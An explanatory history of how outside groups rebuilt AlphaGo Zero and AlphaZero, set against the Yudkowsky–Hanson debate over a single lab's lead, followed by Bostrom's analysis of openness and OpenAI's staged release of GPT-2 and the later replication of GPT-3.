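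They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players fill the cells of a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite edges. A network, the apprentice, generated positions by playing against itself, and a tree search, the expert, analysed each position with 10,000 simulations. The team trained the apprentice to match the share of the expert's visits that each move received, then used the improved apprentice to guide the expert, and repeated the cycle. Their selection rule was the older UCT rule plus a bonus of 100 · P / (1 + N), which is close to AlphaGo Zero's.

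In the paper's tests, a network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, probably because visit shares record when two moves are almost equally good. A search guided by the network beat an unguided one in 97 per cent of games, whereas a search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent.

The finished program won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations a move, and 59 per cent when MoHex ran 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. But the team used a 9 by 9 board, which is smaller than tournament boards, and could not obtain the newer MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than the version they beat. They therefore claimed only that their program was competitive with the best Hex programs.

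Anthony and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero an independently developed version of their method, and the dates support them. DeepMind submitted its paper to a journal before Anthony's team published theirs, but DeepMind's paper appeared later, so neither group could have copied the other's published work. The May version of the Anthony team's method differed from AlphaGo Zero in using only a policy network. The team had developed value networks before AlphaGo Zero appeared but published them afterwards.

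The two groups did share a starting point. The London team had read the 2016 AlphaGo paper and used some of its training techniques, and they adapted their bonus from a formula that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead author, had published with Sylvain Gelly in 2007. The case therefore shows that a small university team could find the next step on its own in little more than a year once AlphaGo was public, but not that someone would soon have invented AlphaGo without DeepMind. If DeepMind had kept AlphaGo Zero secret, rivals would still have had the loop. They would not have known that it could produce the world's strongest Go player, because the London team had used about 100,000 times less computation and had tried only a small board.

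### Chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same program to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi, each starting from random play. Go suits convolutional networks because its rules are the same everywhere on the board. Chess and shogi suit them less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move.

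The changes were small. AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It could no longer use rotated and mirrored copies of positions as extra training data, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. DeepMind dropped the 400-game test and kept updating one network. It encoded the board and moves according to each game's rules, and scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. All other search settings were the same for the three games.

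AlphaZero then played 100-game matches in chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it won 60 games to 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training and Elmo's after less than two. That training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The hardware in the chess match was also unequal, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on conventional processors.

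AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for this with a network that was much better at picking out the lines worth examining. Stockfish scored positions using features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, which experts had designed and tuned over many years and which don't help a program play Go.

DeepMind used the same method from game to game but had to train a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

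### Why the method travels

A competent programmer can learn the essentials of AlphaGo Zero from two formulas and a description of the training loop. The parts were already familiar in 2017. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search for 11 years, a form of the selection rule had been public for six, and many groups were training deep convolutional networks. Readers of the paper therefore mainly had to learn how to combine these parts, and they could test the result with free programs and game records.

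The method also requires little knowledge of the problem. A programmer supplies the rules, a way to represent positions and moves, and a way to score the outcome, and the program learns strategy in training. Researchers in other fields could therefore use it without hiring experts in Go. The *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists related work on planning chemical syntheses (2017), solving Rubik's Cube (2018) and controlling quantum systems (2019). In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample and colleagues used AlphaZero's selection rule to choose steps in mathematical proofs. The rule worked better than an alternative in two of the three settings they tested and worse in the third.

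In its original form, the method needs exact rules, so that the program can work out what each move leads to, and a clear result at the end. Many practical problems have neither, although DeepMind's MuZero (2019) partly addressed this by learning to predict the consequences of moves. AlphaZero also performs much worse when it can run only a few simulations relative to the number of possible moves, according to Grill and colleagues.

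A rival who understood all this in 2017 still had to train a network. DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained networks, and its papers left out some of the settings. Tian and colleagues, one of several groups that rebuilt the system, suspected that generating AlphaGo Zero's self-play games used the most computing power of any part of the training, and they note that DeepMind never disclosed how many machines did this.

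## How others rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, 2017 to 2026

Several groups rebuilt AlphaGo Zero after DeepMind published the method in October 2017. Their experience is relevant to an older argument about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others.

### The argument over DeepMind's lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", their word for an AI system improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the new program as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, AI would advance through accumulated knowledge of each field and through components that many specialised companies made for one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero had few components, and it had become stronger after DeepMind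 discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that, to the extent that nobody else could build it, either Google had TPUs that others could not get, or DeepMind had "a silo of expertise" in making known ideas work, or both. He did not predict how long others would need to build it.

Hanson had answered a similar post in 2016, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He granted that a small, secretive team can make a big jump in a single product. But a nation's economy grows more smoothly, because it combines many products and most of the gain comes from small improvements. He argued that software able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation's economy than a single product, so many teams would probably build it and share much of what they learned. He invited anyone who thought AI was different to compile a dataset of software projects and show that the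 more general AI programs came in bigger jumps.

In October 2017 Hanson replied again. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as procedures for sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he thought one more tool was little evidence that this would change. AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the program it replaced and played better, and he might have given that more weight.

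The rebuilds test whether DeepMind had a lead in Go that others could not close, and how far chips and expertise accounted for that lead. No Go program can settle the two men's dispute, because both cared mainly about AI of much wider ability.

### Who rebuilt it, and when

| Program | Date | Months after DeepMind's paper | Training hardware | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | project began in 2017 | under 3 (to launch) | volunteers' computers | years | strongest open-source program in April 2018 |
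| ELF OpenGo, prototype | April 2018 | 6 | not published | not published | 20–0 against top professionals |
| ELF OpenGo, final model | paper, February 2019 | 16 | 2,008 GPUs | about 16 days | about 150 Elo points above the prototype |
| KataGo | first paper, February 2019 | 16 | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | won 60–64% of games against ELF OpenGo's final model |

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a tree-search Go program called Leela, started Leela Zero within weeks of DeepMind's paper. He had no data centre, so he asked volunteers to lend their computers. Self-play suits this arrangement because each game is independent, so thousands of home machines can play separately and send in the records for training.

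Facebook had far more hardware. Its team under Yuandong Tian, which had built Darkforest, trained a prototype of ELF OpenGo in April 2018 and tested it against four professionals ranked between third and thirtieth in the world. The team paid them, with a substantial bonus for winning, and let them think for as long as they liked, while the program had 50 seconds a move on a single graphics processor. The program won all 20 games. It also beat the late-April version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18.

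Tian and colleagues describe their final model, from a later training run, as arguably comparable to DeepMind's networks of the same size. DeepMind's 40-day network was twice as deep and much stronger. Outsiders could not play against any of DeepMind's networks, so nobody can say exactly when the followers caught up, or with which version.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had a strong program called Fine Art, which Tian and colleagues list among five proprietary implementations outside DeepMind. Outsiders cannot inspect how a closed program was trained, so it is poor evidence of how long a rebuild takes. Tencent also released an open program, PhoenixGo, in 2018. By early 2019, Tian and colleagues had named PhoenixGo and two other open programs, AQ and MiniGo, as playing about as well as Leela Zero.

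The open projects helped one another. Leela Zero's software could run ELF OpenGo's networks, and at times the volunteers trained Leela Zero's own networks on games generated by ELF OpenGo's. Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo's, but also twice as deep.

### What DeepMind's papers left out

Tian and colleagues listed training settings for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their own system, and put a question mark wherever DeepMind's papers omitted a setting or were ambiguous about it. One setting they marked was c, the exploration constant in the selection formula. The team tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best.

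Another missing number controls how several processes share one search. To keep them from all pursuing the same line, the program temporarily treats a position under examination as if it had lost some games, which sends the other processes elsewhere. Facebook guessed that this penalty should be one game, and the guess was sound. A program with a penalty of 0.5 did just as well against that setting, but one with 0.1 won only 22 per cent of its games and one with 5 won 30 per cent.

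DeepMind omitted these numbers but could have printed each in a single line, so they weren't tacit knowledge. Some of the team's other problems more closely resembled those Collins found among the laser builders.

Like DeepMind's network, Facebook's used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers using running averages of their size and spread. In the usual software, those averages lagged behind the changing network, which made the program play worse. The team fixed this by pausing after every 1,000 batches of training to recompute the averages from 50 batches. Early in training, the network also overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became too similar. To correct this, the team drew equal numbers of White and Black wins from the stored games.

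The team accidentally gave the part of the loss that trains move selection 1/362 of its proper weight. The program still learned to play at about amateur dan level, then almost stopped improving. Because the program worked, a newcomer might have mistaken this plateau for the limit of the method.

DeepMind's second paper, on AlphaZero, saved its readers some of this work. Facebook first used AlphaGo Zero's method, in which the machines playing games stop and restart whenever a new network passes its test. It then switched to AlphaZero's method, in which games continue while training updates the network, and generated games more than five times as fast. In a separate comparison, the team trained a small network for 12 hours with each method, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method won 100 games to 0.

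Even Facebook could not reproduce the prototype that beat the professionals, because the team had changed the code while the model was training. In the later run, the program's strength rose and fell a good deal during training, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign that the method was still not fully understood and might need much tuning.

This is evidence of tacit knowledge, but of a mild kind. The Go programmers managed with papers, public programs to compare against and the chance to run another experiment the next day, without the personal contact that the laser builders needed. They also wrote down what they learned. Facebook released its code, its networks and 20 million self-play games, and it added its remedy for batch normalisation to PyTorch, a free software library for machine learning, where later programmers could switch it on with one setting.

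### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

ELF OpenGo showed that a large company could follow DeepMind. David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, showed that the job needed far less hardware. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years and ELF OpenGo's about 74 GPU-years. KataGo took 1.4 GPU-years, using the same type of processor as Facebook, and ended up slightly stronger with a network of the same size. (He first published the paper in February 2019 and later updated it with the 19-day run that these figures describe.)

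Wu kept the basic loop of AlphaGo Zero and changed many details. To measure each change's effect, he removed the changes one at a time from two-day training runs and worked out how much longer the program would have taken to reach the same level without it.

| Part removed | Training needed to reach the same strength |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the score | 1.65 times as much |
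| Whole-board summaries inside the network | 1.60 times |
| Extra information about Go in the input | 1.55 times |
| Mixing quick and full searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try neglected moves, then removing the waste from the training data | 1.25 times |

Mixing quick and full searches resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training between playing many games and searching each move thoroughly. More games, even hasty ones, help a network learn to predict the winner, because each game has only one result. Longer searches help it learn to choose moves, because a short search mostly reproduces the network's own predictions. KataGo at first ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with the full search. That averages 225 simulations a move, so for the same computation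 KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always ran 600, with only a third fewer fully searched positions.

Wu's most valuable change was to train KataGo's network to also predict which player would own each point of the board at the end of the game, and by how much the winner would win. AlphaZero's network learns only whether a player won or lost, so if the player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show that the mistake was there. In KataGo, the same mistake produces large errors in the ownership predictions for that corner, so training can correct how the network judges it. The finished program doesn't use the ownership predictions to choose its moves.

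Convolutional networks detect patterns in small neighbourhoods, so information crosses the board slowly. KataGo addresses this with whole-board summaries: some of its layers compute averages and maximum values over the entire board and feed them back to every point. This helps in Go because the outcome of a local fight can depend on a threat elsewhere on the board.

Wu took several of these ideas from other programs. He adapted Darkforest's prediction of future moves to predict the opponent's reply. He followed Leela Zero in starting with a small network and moving to bigger ones as training went on. Some of the Go information he added concerned ladders, which are long chains of forced captures. Human beginners learn them from a few examples, but ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

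The six factors multiply to about nine, well short of fifty. Wu suspected that the short tests understated the effect of some changes and that engineering differences explained part of the remaining gap, but he lacked the thousands of processors needed to check. The overall saving relative to ELF OpenGo is therefore better established than its causes. Wu also estimated that KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, whose early training had suffered from bugs.

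Wu published his code and networks, and reported that several people had already used the code to reach strong amateur level from scratch, in days, on a single graphics processor. Reaching the top still took a lot of computing, and KataGo's developers had used the computing they saved to make the program stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which targeted KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, reports that KataGo's latest networks had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training. That is about 29 times as much as the run that beat ELF OpenGo, and more than half of what Facebook had used.

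### A rebuild in 2026

Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, rebuilt the system again while on sabbatical. In *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that work which once took a team of DeepMind scientists and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He credited language models that write code. KataGo's methods also deserve some credit, and Jang names KataGo and AlphaGo Zero on the AutoGo website as sources of ideas for his program.

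Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the page that accompanies his code, that his best model wins 77 per cent of its games against the latest stable release of KataGo. If that holds up, one person has surpassed the leading open program on a small budget. But the figure is Jang's own, and he does not state how much search each side had. A Go program with a weaker network can win by searching more. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF OpenGo's simulations added about 200 Elo points.

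He did much of the work through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asking it to run experiments and then discussing the results with it. He found it helpful to have Claude go through the training loop one step at a time and point out any sign of instability. He advises others to alternate between playing games and training on them before trying to do both at once, which is faster but makes faults much harder to trace. He also lost a lot of time on software for coordinating machines, and ended up sending simple commands to each one. Claude did much of the typing and some of the monitoring, but someone still had to know what a healthy training run looks like.

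Jang also had something that nobody outside DeepMind had in 2017, a supply of games by superhuman players. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it makes little sense to run long searches while the network's estimates of who is winning are still worthless. It is easier to train the network first on human games, or on games that an open-source program played against itself, and only then begin self-play. A programmer who uses KataGo's games for this is partly distilling KataGo, but the programmer's costs don't include training KataGo. A few thousand dollars is thus a fair price for a rebuild today, using everything that earlier followers made public, but it would not have bought the same result in 2017, even on today's hardware.

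### Chips, expertise and the length of the lead

Yudkowsky correctly identified the obstacles. Tian and colleagues called thousands of TPUs, Google's specialized chips, an unattainable amount of compute for most researchers, and lack of hardware is the obvious reason Leela Zero's volunteers needed years for what Facebook did in days. But by running 32 self-play programs on each graphics processor, Facebook got roughly half the speed DeepMind reported for a TPU, so a company with enough graphics processors could manage without TPUs. After KataGo, someone with a few dozen could too.

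The need for expertise delayed Facebook more than hardware did. Its later training run reached superhuman strength in nine days, so if the prototype took a similar time, most of the six months went on writing software, finding faults and choosing settings. Six months is short because several groups, not only DeepMind, had the relevant expertise, though it was scarce. Tian had been working on deep networks for Go since 2015, and his team reused Darkforest's game engine and a training platform it had built for other games. Pascutto had also already written a Go program.

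Progress after 2017 looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Improvements came in modest steps from several teams, which borrowed freely from one another, and KataGo gained from knowledge of Go that DeepMind had not used. AlphaGo Zero is the exception because it was a large jump by one laboratory, though Hanson had allowed for such jumps in single products.

A lead in AI could still compound, even though DeepMind's lead in Go did not. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, but a rival could start the same training loop at any time, and the gains eventually tailed off. When Facebook extended its training by a third, it saw hardly any further improvement. More importantly, a program that plays Go can't help design the next training method or chip, so DeepMind's success in Go did not make its researchers faster. Yudkowsky's main argument had been about AI that improves AI,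 and he noted himself that the Go program did not do this. DeepMind also did not try to stay ahead in Go, so its followers only had to match a fixed level of play.

A Go program is also unusually easy to copy. The method depends on exact rules and clear results, and these also make experiments cheap to run. Facebook's engine could process a move in about 1.2 millionths of a second, and KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games. A programmer can tell within days whether a change has helped, and can test the finished program against public rivals or professionals. Jang chose Go for his project partly because data is cheap to generate and results come quickly. He contrasted it with robotics, where experiments are slow and researchers have to maintain collections of real-world data.

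Language has no set of rules from which a program can generate its own training data, and no final score that shows whether a paragraph was good. A developer who wanted to build a model like GPT-2 or GPT-3 had to obtain text as well as processors, and could not count on OpenAI to publish everything else needed.

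## Publish or hold back: GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2017 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-2 and GPT-3 in detailed papers but held back the models, partly because people might misuse them. It kept the largest version of GPT-2 to itself for nine months in 2019, and it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. This was unusual at the time. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code.

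### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered what publishing less might achieve. He treated openness as several separate choices, because a developer can share its scientific ideas, its code, or only what its systems can do. He was mainly concerned with the last stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people.

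If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in compute and data. The leader's margin shrinks, and more developers can build something close to the best. Bostrom thought this could be dangerous. Suppose a laboratory has a working system but needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. With a two-year lead it can wait, but if a rival is one month behind, waiting means losing the lead, possibly to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the only safe version of the system runs a hundred times slower. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the precaution, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

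Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and reducing that risk was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Openness also lets outside experts look for dangers the developer has missed. Bostrom suggested that developers probably fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get less objective feedback on safety.

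It is less clear who would gain influence. Once everyone has the ideas, compute matters more, which favours those who already have money and power. But secrecy can favour large organisations too, as Bostrom showed with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose that an advanced system takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at an average rate of r per year. Someone working alone for y years finds a given idea with probability

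p = 1 − e^(−r·y)

and finds all k of them with probability p^k. A group of n people who share everything among themselves finds each idea with the higher probability q = 1 − e^(−r·n·y). If r is 0.1, y is 5 and k is 3, the lone researcher has a 6 per cent chance of success. A group of ten has a 98 per cent chance, about 16 times as high. If all the ideas but one were public, the group would be only ten times as likely as the individual to find the last one first.

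A developer can reveal what its system can do without giving rivals a design to copy. Doing so gives governments and the public more time to prepare, and helps a government that wants to take over a leading project see when and where to act. Sharing science and code makes such a takeover harder because it spreads the work across more organisations and countries. But in one simple model that Bostrom cites, developers who know more about one another's capabilities race harder and are less likely to end up with a system they can control. The model assumes that this knowledge doesn't help developers build their own systems, which GPT-3 later made look doubtful.

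The costs of openness also depend on timing. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters, so the laboratory could publish early and stop later. But then no one could rely on it to stay open. OpenAI followed roughly this course. It began with openness as part of its public identity, but its 2018 charter warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

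### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word of a text, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in well-rated posts. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, so a rival with enough compute didn't need a new idea to copy it.

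GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI's researchers usually needed a few attempts to get a good sample, though on familiar subjects about half the samples were reasonable. The model also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. The company released a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could already reproduce and publish its results, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. It was not sure the decision was right, and promised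 to discuss it again in six months.

Many language researchers disliked the decision, and Howard (2019) reported the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that the academic response was largely negative. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. A supporter of the decision replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true.

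OpenAI called its approach to releasing GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". As Shevlane and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI adapted this into a staged release, publishing four sizes of the model one at a time and watching what people did with each.

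| 2019 | Largest model open to everyone | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four models |
| August | 774 million | first version of a report on the release, standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | updated report |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with partners it chose itself, and four universities and institutes studied misuse, detection and bias. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

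In August OpenAI reported that, in research at Cornell University, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped select GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. Software for detecting machine-written text was right at most about 95 per cent of the time, and OpenAI thought that a practical detector might need 99.9 per cent or more. If 100 of every 10,000 texts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 texts that people had written.

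OpenAI also concluded that laboratories could coordinate, though with difficulty. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face had held back its own large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had done the same with Grover, a similar model they had built together to study machine-written disinformation.

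This restraint was voluntary. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make OpenAI's partial release futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that in computer security the delay is often only about a month. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also rebuilt GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

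By August Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. It then published the training code but not the model. Nvidia sells the chips this code runs on, so it had a commercial reason to make training easier. Gokaslan later said that with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that they had found little evidence of misuse. They had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They could not observe state-backed groups this way, though they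 knew that several governments had experimented with the model. They also acknowledged that secrecy could no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could rebuild it.

The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get a language model to produce convincing messages consistently without close human supervision.

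### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, offered a general way to think about such decisions. They asked whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces its misuse, and set aside other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth.

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. It also depends on whether they can use it, since some would never read or understand the research and others would lack the money or skills to apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who can apply a result but could not have discovered it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Defensive research can help attackers too, because those who know how a detector works can learn to evade it.

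Defenders may also know about the problem already, in which case they learn little from publication. If they don't, the value of publishing depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can write a patch to remove it within weeks, and many computers install patches automatically. A flaw in physical locks is harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

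By this reasoning, GPT-2 was more like the locks than the software, because no patch could stop readers from believing a plausible article. Detectors made many mistakes, attackers could adapt the model to evade them, and each website would have had to install its own. Defenders could learn from seeing what the model could do, but OpenAI showed them much of this through its samples and partnerships. The people in the Goldilocks zone were programmers who could run a language model but could not afford to train one. Well-funded state groups could have trained their own, and unskilled users needed someone to build them a simple website, which one enthusiast did in May 2019.

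Publishing the paper while withholding the weights was therefore a reasonable compromise. It informed researchers but gave less help to programmers without a training budget. It could work only until someone else published an equivalent model.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, and not excuse publishing on the ground that somebody else soon will. If ten laboratories each reason that another will publish anyway, all ten may publish even though each would have preferred that none did. This is a good argument about what rule a field should adopt, but a laboratory acting without such a rule still has to predict what its own restraint will achieve, and one other group can undo that restraint by publishing.

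### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's May 2020 paper described its design and training settings, and approved customers could use the model online.

Cottier classed seven of the nine models in his Rethink Priorities study as GPT-3-like. He distinguishes several ways an organisation can acquire such a model. Replication means training a new model from scratch with the same design and scoring within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. Incremental research means making a fairly small change to the method and getting a model that is as good or better. Open publication means the original developer makes the model available, so nobody else has to train one.

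Companies that could copy GPT-3 exactly had little reason to do so. A different model attracts more attention, is easier to publish, and may do something the original does badly, such as writing Chinese. All the comparable models Cottier found that preceded Meta's OPT-175B came from incremental research, and none had widely available weights. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Google's PaLM had 540 billion, while DeepMind's Chinchilla used its training compute more efficiently.

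Cottier counts 7 months from GPT-3's publication to Gopher, and 23 months to access to OPT-175B's weights. Both figures depend on which start and end dates are used.

The 7 months run from OpenAI's paper to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020. But Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 about 7 months before it published the paper. If so, DeepMind reached GPT-3's level about 14 months after OpenAI did. Outsiders learned of Gopher only in December 2021, when DeepMind published its own paper.

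Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its paper four months sooner, and DeepMind nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but he does not estimate by how much.

The 23 months may understate how long outsiders had to wait. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's standard for a replication. Readers of his study objected that people who used the models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier accepted that it was very likely significantly less capable overall and wrote that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. He had also been 90 per cent confident that in November 2022, some 30 months after GPT-3's publication, there was no clearly better model that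 anyone could download without approval.

However, 23 months is probably too long as a measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Cottier estimates that Meta's project lasted 78 days, so most of the time had passed before it began. Google and DeepMind could have made a copy much earlier, but they built other models instead and did not release the weights. A copy is published only when someone is both able and willing to make one, and several groups were able to copy GPT-2 for some time before anyone was willing.

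### Publicity, money and skill

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their later peak. Then, in July 2020, early users of the online service began posting examples of its output, including working computer code, and searches peaked later that month. OpenAI had withheld the weights from these users, but their posts still showed other people what the model could be used for.

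In Cottier's view, that was all Google and DeepMind had lacked. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought their work on large language models forward by six months, with a range of one to eighteen. Geoffrey Irving, who is named last on the Gopher paper, told him that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push" at DeepMind. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Cottier could not tell how much of the effect came from the paper, the later publicity or inside knowledge.

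Smaller organisations needed more than encouragement. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B show what a copy cost, and how quickly the cost fell.

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

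These figures are rough, and the total for GPT-3 could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Part of the saving came from better hardware, since the Nvidia chips that Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Other developers had also published useful software and advice in the meantime.

EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked part-time, tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed. The cloud-computing company CoreWeave let the collective use its chips for free, but could not provide enough of them. EleutherAI's best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's published settings saved the project about a month. The lack of published training code delayed it by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two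 weeks.

It is hard to tell whether EleutherAI lacked only the money to build a full copy of GPT-3, or also the skill. Sid Black, a lead contributor, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the group had the skill and lacked only the compute. Cottier considered this overconfident, because the group never had to deal with the problems that appear only in a training run of that size. If the group did have the skill, a sponsor with a few million dollars could have made a public copy of GPT-3 possible before Meta released its own.

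BigScience, an international research project that recruited contributors openly, did find such a sponsor. French public agencies gave it €3 million of computing time on a state supercomputer. In 2022 the project released BLOOM for anyone to download, though Cottier came to think that BLOOM too was significantly less capable than GPT-3.

### What withholding bought

OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 from the public for nine months, though after about six anyone could download the Brown students' version. The delay did little to hold back other laboratories, several of which had already built their own models, and mainly affected people who could have used GPT-2 but not trained it. Meanwhile, researchers made some of the first measurements of how convincing machine-written news was and how badly detectors worked. OpenAI also persuaded some other developers, at least for a while, to think about misuse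 before they published.

Secrecy also encouraged some groups to rebuild the models. Bostrom had remarked that trying to keep something secret can draw more attention to it. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 to make a point about OpenAI's decision, and Meta and BigScience both presented their models as a response to closed models from big companies.

Withholding GPT-3's weights did almost nothing to slow Google and DeepMind, which could train their own models once they saw a reason to. Only keeping the results secret could have delayed them, and Cottier guesses that the delay would have been only about six months. OpenAI could not have sold access to the model during that time without revealing what the model could do. Delaying the paper by a few months may therefore have done more to preserve OpenAI's lead than withholding the weights for two years.

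Keeping the weights private worked much better against everyone else. For about two years, most people who wanted a model of this quality had to use someone else's service and accept its rules and prices. Cottier estimates that generating 150 million words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service, while someone running BLOOM could do it for $240.

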